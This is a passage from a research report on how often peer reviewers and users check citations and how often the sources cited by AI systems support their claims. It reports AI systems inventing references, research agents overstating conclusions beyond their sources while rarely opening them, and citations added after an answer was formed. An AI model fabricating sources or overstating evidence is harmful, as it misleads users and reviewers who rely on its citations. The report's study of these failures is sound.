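Respondents were asked what makes checking difficult and could choose any number of reasons from a list. Lack of time was the most common choice (87.7 percent), followed by difficulty finding the exact statement in the source (63.1 percent), mental effort (47.3 percent), unfamiliarity with the field (43.3 percent), lack of access to the cited paper (40.4 percent) and not knowing why the authors had chosen that source (36.9 percent). The option about finding the statement referred to a "long or complex" source such as a book, so the 63.1 percent doesn't measure how many reviewers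 have this difficulty with an ordinary conference paper.

Of the 188 respondents who consult reviewer guidelines, 95 had never seen them mention citation checking, 79 had seen a brief overview and 14 had seen detailed instructions. The 14 may have had other conferences or journals in mind, since the six sets of guidelines contained no detailed instructions.

Respondents who paid more attention to guidelines reported more thorough checking. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that even vague guidelines shape what reviewers do. It could equally be that conscientious people both read guidelines and check citations, or that people who want to seem conscientious say they do both.

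In the survey, reviewers who trusted citations more also reported checking them more, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis that trust replaces checking. It is weak because the trust question was about a paper the person had recently reviewed, and a reviewer who had checked that paper's citations and found them sound would naturally rate them as trustworthy.

Reviewers answered an open-ended question about what tools would help them. The most common request, from 72 people, was for a tool that finds the exact supporting passage. There were also 38 requests for help judging whether a claim reflects its source faithfully, 28 for a way to see the reference by hovering or clicking, and 15 for a check that the source exists. The most precise AI citation systems already provide something close to the top request, so these reviewers at least believe that more precise links would help them.

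Although 159 of the 203 would use AI to some extent, fewer than one in ten would let it check any type of citation without their involvement.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Fang and colleagues contacted 6,455 people, and 226 (3.5 percent) finished the survey. The rate was 4.25 percent for CHI authors and 2.84 percent for AAAI authors. They had to leave out researchers in China because the payment service did not offer the $10 gift cards there.

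People who complete a 49-question survey about citation checking probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and they may exaggerate how much they check. Both problems would make checking look more common than it is, although a low response rate can also distort results in unexpected ways. So we can't use the survey to estimate what share of citations reviewers check, or even what share of reviewers check any.

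The ranking of citation types is more reliable because it rests largely on comparisons between answers from the same person. Someone who exaggerates their diligence is likely to do so for both methods and background citations. Lack of time was a common complaint among those who answered, but it is also the most respectable reason to give, and the figure doesn't show that they would check more if they had more time.

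In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a smaller group of researchers, mostly in AI and computer security. They report that 76.7 percent of reviewers do not thoroughly check references, but that figure is based on only 30 people. Seven said they check the reference section carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. Even if the 30 were a random sample, the true share of careful reviewers could be anywhere from about 12 to 41 percent.

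The questions also cover less than what this report means by checking. When asked what they look for in a reference list, 28 of the 30 reviewers chose missing related work, and about ten chose whether the papers exist. The options did not include whether a source supports the claim. Two reviewers said they frequently click a link in a submission's bibliography to verify that a paper exists, 13 said they do so occasionally, nine rarely and six never.

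Authors described their own habits more favorably. Of 84 who answered, 48 said they verify "every single time" that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. Yet 38 of the 84 were willing to cite a paper from its title or abstract when they couldn't get the full text. Of 94 respondents, 39 admitted having copied a reference entry from the internet without checking it, though 26 of those said they did so rarely. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence. Asked who is primarily responsible for verifying references, 86 of the 94 said authors and three said reviewers.

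### Invented references in reviewed papers

People's accounts of their own checking are always open to doubt, so it helps to look at the errors they let through. Misquotations are hard to count, because raters have to read the source and may disagree. References to works that don't exist are much easier to count. Nobody can compare a claim with such a source, so if an invented reference appears in a published paper, either nobody tried to check it, or someone tried and did not get it removed.

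Since 2023, authors using AI tools have been putting invented references into manuscripts, mostly unintentionally. This amounts to a natural experiment on peer review, similar to studies where researchers deliberately plant errors in manuscripts.

The clearest count from a single conference comes from NeurIPS 2025, where GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified these references and notes that three to five reviewers had read each paper. Some of the references were recognizable as fake without a search, including one that gave its author as "Firstname Lastname" and another that credited "John Smith and Jane Doe".

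In four cases the main fault was a working link to a real but different paper, which might have satisfied a reviewer who clicked it. Ansari argues that layers of deception like this explain why reviewers missed the fakes. That may be true of some, but the data contain no evidence that a reviewer looked at any of them, and the placeholder "Firstname Lastname" would fool almost no one who read it.

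Other computing conferences have the same problem:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers contained an invented reference, and half of those were from the most recent conference.
- In research on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers after checking 464 candidates by hand. At the SIGCSE conference, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One reference had a real title and the right conference, but every author was wrong.
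- Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 assistants spent about a month going through them. They confirmed 739 as invalid, in 604 papers (1.07 percent).

The invalid references in the last study include 136 real works cited with serious errors in their details, so "invalid" doesn't mean "invented by AI". One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and Xu and colleagues traced it to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers. They could not trace the other 603 references, some of which date from before chatbots. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89 percent from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. Peer review was therefore letting untraceable references through before AI made them more common.

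### Estimates for science as a whole

An analysis led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University used AI to screen about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that one in 277 papers from 2026 contained a fabricated reference, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Nature* and the company Grounded AI separately estimated that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI, according to the same article.

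Some researchers were unhappy with the method. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that the description lacked considerable detail, although the team had validated the approach on 500 records. But the steep rise agrees with other work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of references that matched no known work before AI tools spread, treated that as the normal level of error, and counted only the excess. This meant they didn't have to decide whether each reference was fake. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references across four large collections of papers in 2025.

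### What a surviving fake can tell us

Reviewers who spot-check references can still miss a single fake in a long list, so these counts don't by themselves show that reviewers don't check. Suppose a paper has 50 references, one of them invented, and each of four reviewers looks up five at random. Each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of missing the fake, so the chance that all four miss it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Most affected papers are roughly like this example. At NeurIPS, 92 percent of them had only one or two invented references.

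Papers with many fake references are much stronger evidence. In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz described a 2025 paper in a cancer journal in which 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated. Anyone who looked up three of those 30 at random would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. It is hard to believe that anyone at the journal did so and then acted on the result.

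Counts of published fakes also leave out the ones that reviewers and editors caught. Without knowing how many fakes were submitted, we can't calculate the share that reviewers and editors catch. Topaz reports that an AI tool put an invented reference into a commentary Topaz was preparing for a journal. Topaz had checked the references and missed it, but the journal's editor queried it.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring how often reviewers check citations. They took 2,241 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) that contained references matching no known work, and traced them to their published versions in journals. In those versions, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained.

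We can ask how much spot-checking would produce that result. If three reviewers each look up a share *f* of the references at random, and every fake they look up disappears, then the share of fakes that survive is

(1 − f)³ = 0.853

which gives *f* ≈ 0.05, or two to three references in a list of 50. This is only an illustration, since reviewers don't choose at random, but it is about the same small share that the interviewee with the hundred citations thought worth attention.

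The 85.3 percent figure could be too high or too low. The sample excludes papers that journals rejected because of fake references, so the real catch rate may be higher. But authors may have found some of the fakes themselves, or cut a reference while shortening the text, so reviewers may have caught fewer than the figure suggests.

Screening before publication has a similar record. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references got past moderators at arXiv, a large preprint server. By August 2025, rejected submissions had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones, but moderators don't set out to audit reference lists, so they probably rejected most of the papers with invented references for other faults. Journal quality doesn't help much either. Journals in the top tenth by impact had noticeably fewer invented references and those in the bottom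 tenth had more, with no clear trend in between.

Reviewers probably catch an even smaller share of misquotations than of invented references, because searching for a title can't expose a misquotation. Anyone who tried to read an invented reference would immediately find that it doesn't exist, so the survival of so many fakes suggests that reviewers seldom try to read the works cited. The main exception is a reviewer who knows the cited work well enough to spot a misquotation from memory.

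### A court filing and a consultancy report

Reviewers outside science have also let invented references through. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, the passenger's lawyers submitted a filing in March 2023 that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 order, the lawyer who signed the filing had not read any of the decisions. A colleague had done the research, and the signer had looked the filing over mainly for flow and grammar. About two weeks after the filing, the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the decisions.

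Unlike peer reviewers, the airline's lawyers had a motive to check citations, because a bad one from the other side helped their client. Lawyers have still filed invented citations. The Thomson Reuters Institute described AI hallucinations as "still pervasive in legal filings" in the title of an article that Zhao and colleagues cite. They also cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report about a top law firm that acknowledged hallucinations in one of its own filings.

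In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte also delivered a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent works. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed them after publication. Deloitte issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee, about 98,000 Australian dollars by Ansari's account. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that a publication by KPMG, another large consultancy, was full of AI hallucinations.

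We can't tell from these cases how often lawyers or consultants check their sources. We know about the invented court decisions and the Deloitte references only because someone outside the firm looked them up, and we don't hear about filings or reports that nobody looks into. But in both cases, the people who approved the document had the references in front of them and accepted them.

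## How often does an AI system's cited source fail to support the claim?

How much it matters that reviewers skip checks depends on how often those checks would find a problem. Researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of claims by AI systems with their cited sources, usually with a language model as the judge. The failure rates they report range from about one in ten to more than half. Some of that range reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from differences in what each team counted as a failure.

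### Sources that don't exist or won't open

A citation fails completely if the source doesn't exist. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) put each of 70 questions about orthopaedic treatment to ChatGPT-5 five times and asked for references. Medical students looked up all 2,736 references in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and classed 195 of them (7.1 percent) as fabricated. The true figure may be slightly lower, because they also counted real studies that aren't in PubMed as fabricated. Fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that every AI tool tested except OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine, returned invented references.

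Citations can also fail because their links are dead. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities to ten AI models with web search. Depending on the model, between 2.1 and 15.5 percent of the citations led to pages that were no longer available. One model cited an excellent source, the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, at a web address that had stopped working months earlier.

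Either fault shows up as soon as someone clicks the link or searches for the title. Most other failures don't.

### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model split these into single-fact claims and compared 98,020 of them with the cited pages. It judged 11.0 percent unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0 percent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 percent, and cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4 percent. Two people re-examined 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

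Two other teams found much higher rates. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, audited Overviews for the *New York Times* using short factual questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 health questions in September.

| Audit | Questions | Each claim compared with | Judge | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, about half on sports | All pages cited in the Overview | Grok 4.1 | 11% |
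| Oumi | Short factual questions | Extracts that Google's links point to | Oumi's own model | 33% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, 44 words on average | Pages cited for that statement | Oumi's public model, corrected using human labels | 43% |

The highest rate is about four times the lowest, even though both are for the same product in the same year. An Overview typically cites eight pages, and in the first audit a claim passed if any of them supported it. Oumi checked claims only against the extracts, so a claim could fail even if the next paragraph of the page supported it. The rate also depends on the questions. In the trending searches, Overviews about health had the highest share of supported claims, at 95 percent, though there were only 74 claims. The health questions in the third audit were longer and harder.

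Using a model instead of people to judge whether sources support claims can by itself change the measured failure rate by ten percentage points. Agnoli and colleagues used a model that classified 53 percent of cited statements as unsupported. The model was stricter than the people who labelled a sample of 100, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 43 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 31 to 55.

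The lowest figure, 11 percent, may be too high because the program didn't read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5 percent. Weather forecasts also raised it, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the program read them.

Even so, these rates make checking worthwhile. A reviewer who checked five claims picked at random from many Overviews would have about a 44 percent chance of finding an unsupported one at the lowest rate in the table, and about a 94 percent chance at the highest. Unsupported claims also cluster in particular Overviews. In the first audit, 42 percent of Overviews had none, compared with about 22 percent if the same number of unsupported claims had been scattered at random. So a reviewer who finds one unsupported claim has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

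### Relevant pages that don't back the claim

AI research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations supported the facts in the claim.

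For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 94 percent of citations led to a page on the right subject, but the judge found that only 48 percent supported the claim. At least 46 percent were therefore relevant but, according to the judge, didn't support the claim. A reviewer who checked only the page's subject would accept all of these.

The pass rates are probably too low. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge, another language model, also had to fail any claim it was uncertain about.

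More searching lowered the pass rates. As the limit on the agent's actions rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79 to 17 percent and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine.

Seo and colleagues' audit is much larger, with 761,495 citations that they could evaluate. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and it classified 30.6 percent of the citations as distorting the source, with rates from 12.3 to 44.9 percent for individual models. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. The team calls its rates lower bounds because its software couldn't open many forum pages, which the researchers consider the most likely to cause problems. That reasoning makes sense for source quality but not for distortion, since a model can quote a forum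 post accurately.

An unsupported citation doesn't always mean that the model made the claim up. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In one of them, AI-Q, 85 percent of the errors in the final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. Only about 31 percent of that agent's errors were claims with no basis in the notes it had received. In the rest, the information was in the notes but the source was missing or incomplete. Both kinds of error look much the same to a reviewer, who has to search further to find out whether the claim is correct.

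### Claims that go further than the evidence

Partial support is harder to catch, because a reviewer who opens the source finds a passage that seems to agree with the claim. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured how often research agents draw conclusions stronger than their sources support. In one report, an agent wrote that a method of training AI on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of data differing between institutions. The cited papers showed only that the method reduces the problem.

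For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent gathered supporting passages from the cited documents and another gathered passages that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues regard a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

They tested seven systems, including the newest models in any of these audits. Depending on the set of questions, 23 to 32 percent of conclusions from two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Google's Gemini Deep Research. These figures are uncertain, since a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of the conclusions that the judge had flagged. They also cover only a report's main conclusions. Its ordinary sentences may stay closer to the sources.

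The agents rarely opened the documents they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent and relied almost entirely on short search extracts for the rest.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents, along with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

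### Poor sources, quoted correctly

A cited source can also support the claim and still be a bad basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats this as a question of whether the source is adequate for the user's situation and what they intend to do. For example, a personal blog may be an adequate source for a recipe but not for a drug dose.

Seo and colleagues scored each source by its type and the subject of the question, and judged 27.1 percent unsuitable. The measure is crude because a careful blog by a specialist gets the same score as a careless one. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0 percent of the time but distorted 42.3 percent of what it cited. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1 percent of the time but distorted only 12.3 percent of what it cited. Ranking models by support alone would therefore miss source choice,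 which is GPT-5's main strength and Claude Haiku's main weakness.

The text of an answer may not show whether its sources are reliable or accurately represented. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Models from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100 percent of their citations misrepresented the cited page.

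### Claims that nobody can verify

Some AI systems now read the literature, run experiments and write up the results themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited four of these systems, including their own, XCIENTIST, in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*. They separated claims that didn't match the evidence from claims that couldn't be judged because the records were too incomplete.

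Of XCIENTIST's 103 claims that depended on earlier research, the audit confirmed a mismatch in one and couldn't verify 12. Of the other three systems' 59 such claims, it confirmed a mismatch in six and couldn't verify 34. The headline "claim drift rate" adds the two categories together, which can mislead. On one task, a system called InternAgent-1.5 had a drift rate of 100 percent for claims that the method described was the one it had run, but the audit had confirmed no mismatches and was simply unable to verify any of the 16 claims.

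Wang and colleagues built one of the systems they compared, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. It is still useful to separate checks a reviewer can't complete from checks that find an error, because the reviewer learns something different from each. Agnoli and colleagues set aside statements whose cited pages they couldn't fully read, whereas Onweller and colleagues counted uncertain cases as failures.

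### Cited documents and influential documents

A source can support a claim without having played any part in producing it, as Khan and Bhuyan showed by planting a model's own words in another passage. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, propose a way to measure influence. They remove one document, have the model answer again, and see what changes:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of cited documents)

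Each change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

In one worked example, a small model received ten documents and was asked whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong. But when documents were removed to test their influence, only one of the two cited documents counted as influential, along with seven of the eight uncited ones.

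The idea is sound, but the example is weak evidence for it. The ten documents had an average influence score of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so even the lowest must have scored about 0.65 or more. Removing any one of them therefore changed most of the answer's wording. The model may have just reworded its answer whenever its input changed. Faizan and Alharthi also left this test out of their full run of 7,405 questions because it would have taken too much computing.

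Van Dort and Heuss provide better evidence, having looked inside a model that answers from retrieved passages. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), they found that attaching a citation and taking the statement from the cited passage are separable, so a citation doesn't show where the statement came from.

Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's Overviews were no more accurate by physicians' standards when their statements had better support, and that those with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Google's model may have answered from what it learned in training and found sources afterwards, though the study can't rule out other explanations. Most of the points Overviews lost for accuracy were for omissions, and comparing a claim with its source doesn't reveal what the answer left out. A reviewer who checks every citation in a medical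 answer could still approve dangerously incomplete advice.

### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge the output of four AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article, its publisher, its date and its web address. The tools got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong. This test measured whether a tool could find the origin of a passage, so it is weak evidence of how often a cited page supports a claim.

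Links from the leading models now usually work, but it is much less clear that the linked pages support the claims more often than before. Oumi's audit offers the most direct comparison over time, because Oumi put the same questions to Google's AI Overviews before and after Google changed the underlying model. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent, while the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Google said the study had "serious holes". A single unsupported side detail was enough for an answer to fail, though the same rule applied to both versions.

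Comparing rates from different audits is risky, even when the subject is the same. Wu and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, found that between 50 and 90 percent of answers from seven models were not fully supported by their sources, but for GPT-4o with web search, only about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported. The rate for answers is higher because a single unsupported statement makes even a long answer count as a failure.

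The 11 percent for AI Overviews should also be compared cautiously with the roughly 17 percent of quotations in medical papers that contain an error, because the two rates were measured differently. Raters of medical papers compare a quotation with the one work it cites and count small slips. The Overviews audit checked single facts against about eight pages at once and accepted vague support. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same task. Singha Roy and colleagues cite one such study, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined about 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise beyond the source, although the models in that study are now old.

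## How often do people open the sources attached to AI answers?

Browsing records suggest that few people open the sources cited in AI answers often enough to find one that doesn't support its claim, though anyone who opened them regularly would soon find one. Published figures for how often people click range from about 1 percent to more than 40 percent, but they measure different things, such as the share of page visits that include a click or the share of people who say they click often.

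### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that in March 2025, people clicked a source cited in the AI summary in 1 percent of their visits to Google results pages that had an AI summary.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes how an app recorded every web address that 900 US adults visited on their tracked devices, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI summary, and 58 percent of the participants saw at least one. By a rough calculation, those people saw an average of 25 to 30 summaries each in the month. If they opened a cited source from 1 percent of summaries, the average person would do so once every three or four months.

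The app recorded the addresses of the pages people visited but not their clicks, so the researchers ran each search again in April and counted a click if the next page a person had visited matched one of the first three sources in the summary. This method missed clicks on later sources and on any source that Google cited in March but not in April. It also overcounted some clicks, because a visit to a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results was counted as a click on the summary. Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

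The method counted clicks on only three of the cited pages, so it could well have missed more than half of the clicks. The 2026 audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that a summary typically cites eight pages. If people clicked all eight equally often, a measured rate of 1 percent would mean a true rate of about 2.7 percent, which is still low.

People also clicked an ordinary result less often when a summary appeared, in 8 percent of visits compared with 15 percent. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits with a summary and 16 percent without one. Questions and long searches are more likely to produce summaries, so the kind of search could explain some of these differences. Chapekis and colleagues still found the differences after adjusting for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they don't claim that the summaries caused them.

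### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test how Google's AI summaries affect clicks. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension that recorded their clicks for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension also removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95 percent of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

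According to PPC Land's account of the revised paper, in searches that would normally produce an AI summary, people who saw the summary made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.62 for people who didn't see it. With the summary, 73 percent of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54 percent without it. In searches that would not normally produce one, the two groups behaved alike. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks and got similar results.

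These figures include clicks from anywhere on the results page, most of them on ordinary results. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen wrote that about 8 percent of all clicks came from citations inside summaries. That is about three clicks on cited sources per 100 summaries if "all clicks" means only clicks from pages with a summary, or about ten if it also includes clicks from searches without one.

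The experiment and Pew's study found similar results when measured as a share of clicks. Pew's participants clicked a cited source in 1 percent of visits and an ordinary result in 8 percent, so roughly one click in nine went to a cited source. Sen told Seufert that the experiment's share was higher than the one Pew reported, but Pew's 1 percent is a share of visits. Either the people in the experiment made more clicks of every kind, or the extension was better at recording them.

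With AI summaries hidden, people visited an outside page in 46 percent of searches, compared with 27 percent when summaries were shown. The extra visits weren't necessarily checks, because someone who clicks a result when there is no summary is usually looking for an answer, not verifying one. But that person does see a source. People also stayed on the pages about as long with summaries hidden and were no more likely to leave within ten seconds, so the extra visits weren't especially careless.

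The experiment doesn't show what effect the citations had, because every summary people saw included them. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. That group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual (this time counting searches with and without summaries). Many people left the AI Mode group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

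### Students who had to judge the answers

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates ask nine AI systems questions, study each answer and evaluate its accuracy. This task is closer to a reviewer's work than an ordinary Google search is. The instructions didn't mention references, so the students could decide for themselves whether to open any.

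Hover and click rates for references were below 25 percent for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Its click rate is close to the 9.77 percent checking rate in Ding and colleagues' experiment on trust.

It is unclear whether the 12 percent is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked 12 percent of references, they opened about one per answer, which would be respectable. If they clicked at least one reference in 12 percent of answers, they judged the other 88 percent without opening any references. Ouyang and Narechania treat the rates as evidence of "limited verification activity", which fits the second reading better.

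The study had only 12 students, so the exact numbers don't matter much. Students might also have known the answers to some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. Still, they evidently didn't open most of the references, even though they were told to evaluate accuracy.

### Answers that name no source to open

AI answers sometimes mention evidence without giving the user anything to open. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations with AI systems. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of those answers, 31.9 percent invoked a source with words such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33 percent contained a web address.

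Both figures need correcting, in opposite directions. Biswas and Lin identified the source language by matching word patterns, and only about two thirds of the matches in a small sample they checked were correct. That would lower the 31.9 percent to about 21 percent, though the software may also have missed some cases.

The 1.33 percent is probably much too low as a measure of what users saw. In these records, only 0.5 percent of the answers from Perplexity, an AI search tool, contained a web address. Yet Ouyang and Narechania found that all nine systems they examined, including Perplexity, place references within the answer. Most likely, many links disappeared when people shared or exported the conversations. Biswas and Lin say that their figures describe the released records.

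The study also measured how users responded. A language model labelled each user's next message as one of the following:

- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation without offering a different answer, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging:** the user disputes the answer, points out an error or proposes a correction. A message that both checks and challenges counts as challenging.
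- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers. The records contain no clicks, so this figure doesn't measure how often users opened the sources. A user who opened a source, found that it supported the claim and moved on would count as accepting the answer. Someone who asked "Are you sure?" and believed the reply would count as checking, even though the system's reply was the only evidence they saw.

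The 28.7 percent also excludes answers the user didn't reply to, so it doesn't cover people who read an answer and left. Much of the scrutiny occurred in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70 percent of the answers.

When an answer contained a web address, users were 1.73 times as likely to check it rather than accept it, and 1.86 times as likely to challenge it rather than accept it, after adjusting for the topic, the platform and several other factors. If links simply reassured people, we would expect the opposite. But sceptical users may be more likely to ask for links, so this is weak evidence that links encourage scrutiny.

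### What people say they do

Surveys suggest much more checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they verified AI answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

The three most common ways to double-check AI answers were reviewing the sources the AI provided, searching online for more information, and looking at what other people had said. Respondents most often said they double-checked to make sure of the facts for themselves (58.5 percent) or before sharing them with others (52.2 percent). Fewer (38.9 percent) cited an important or high-stakes subject.

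For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Of those who had seen AI-generated search answers in the past week, 33 percent said they always or often clicked the links, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never.

Among people who trusted AI search answers, 46 percent said they always or often clicked the source links, compared with 20 percent of people who distrusted the answers. The Reuters Institute takes this as a sign that people use the links to learn more rather than to check the answer. It also suggests that people may come to trust AI answers because they have clicked the links and found that the sources match.

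In a UK study by the polling company Ipsos, 26 percent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34 percent for a Google search with an AI summary and 37 percent for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). The study was done for the Association of Online Publishers, whose members lose money when people don't click, and Reeves writes from the publishers' perspective.

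In the Ipsos study, about a third of people felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and about a third felt the same way if they completely trusted it. Citing a well-known publisher could therefore make people less likely to open the page.

In the newest survey, 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Researchers asked the question in 27 countries and territories for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 9 percent of respondents there used chatbots for news, so those who said always or often made up 4 percent of all respondents. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported the 4 percent under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources", which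 can mislead because most of the people surveyed don't use chatbots for news.

### Why the surveys and the browsing records disagree

| Source | What it counts | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicks on the first three cited sources | Visits to pages with an AI summary | 1% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicks on ChatGPT's references | Answers or references (unclear) | 12% |
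| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People who say they always or often click | People who saw an AI search answer that week | 33% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | People who say they always or often click | All respondents | 4% |
| GIJN, same survey | People who say they always or often click | People who use chatbots for news | 42% |
| Reeves | People who say they would click a media link | ChatGPT users | 26% |

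Some of these figures are compatible, because a person who checks one AI answer in 50 can truthfully say that they verify answers some of the time. The 94.7 percent in Warren and colleagues' survey therefore shows that most people check occasionally, but it doesn't measure how many answers they check. Many of those checks are also web searches that don't involve opening the attached source.

The Reuters Institute's 33 percent is much harder to reconcile with the browsing data. If "often" means at least half the time and everyone sees the same number of AI answers, people would be clicking on at least 16 percent of answers, even if the other two thirds of people never clicked. The Reuters Institute describes its results as "broadly in line" with Pew's tracking data, but 16 percent is far above Pew's 1 percent, and missed clicks are unlikely to explain the gap.

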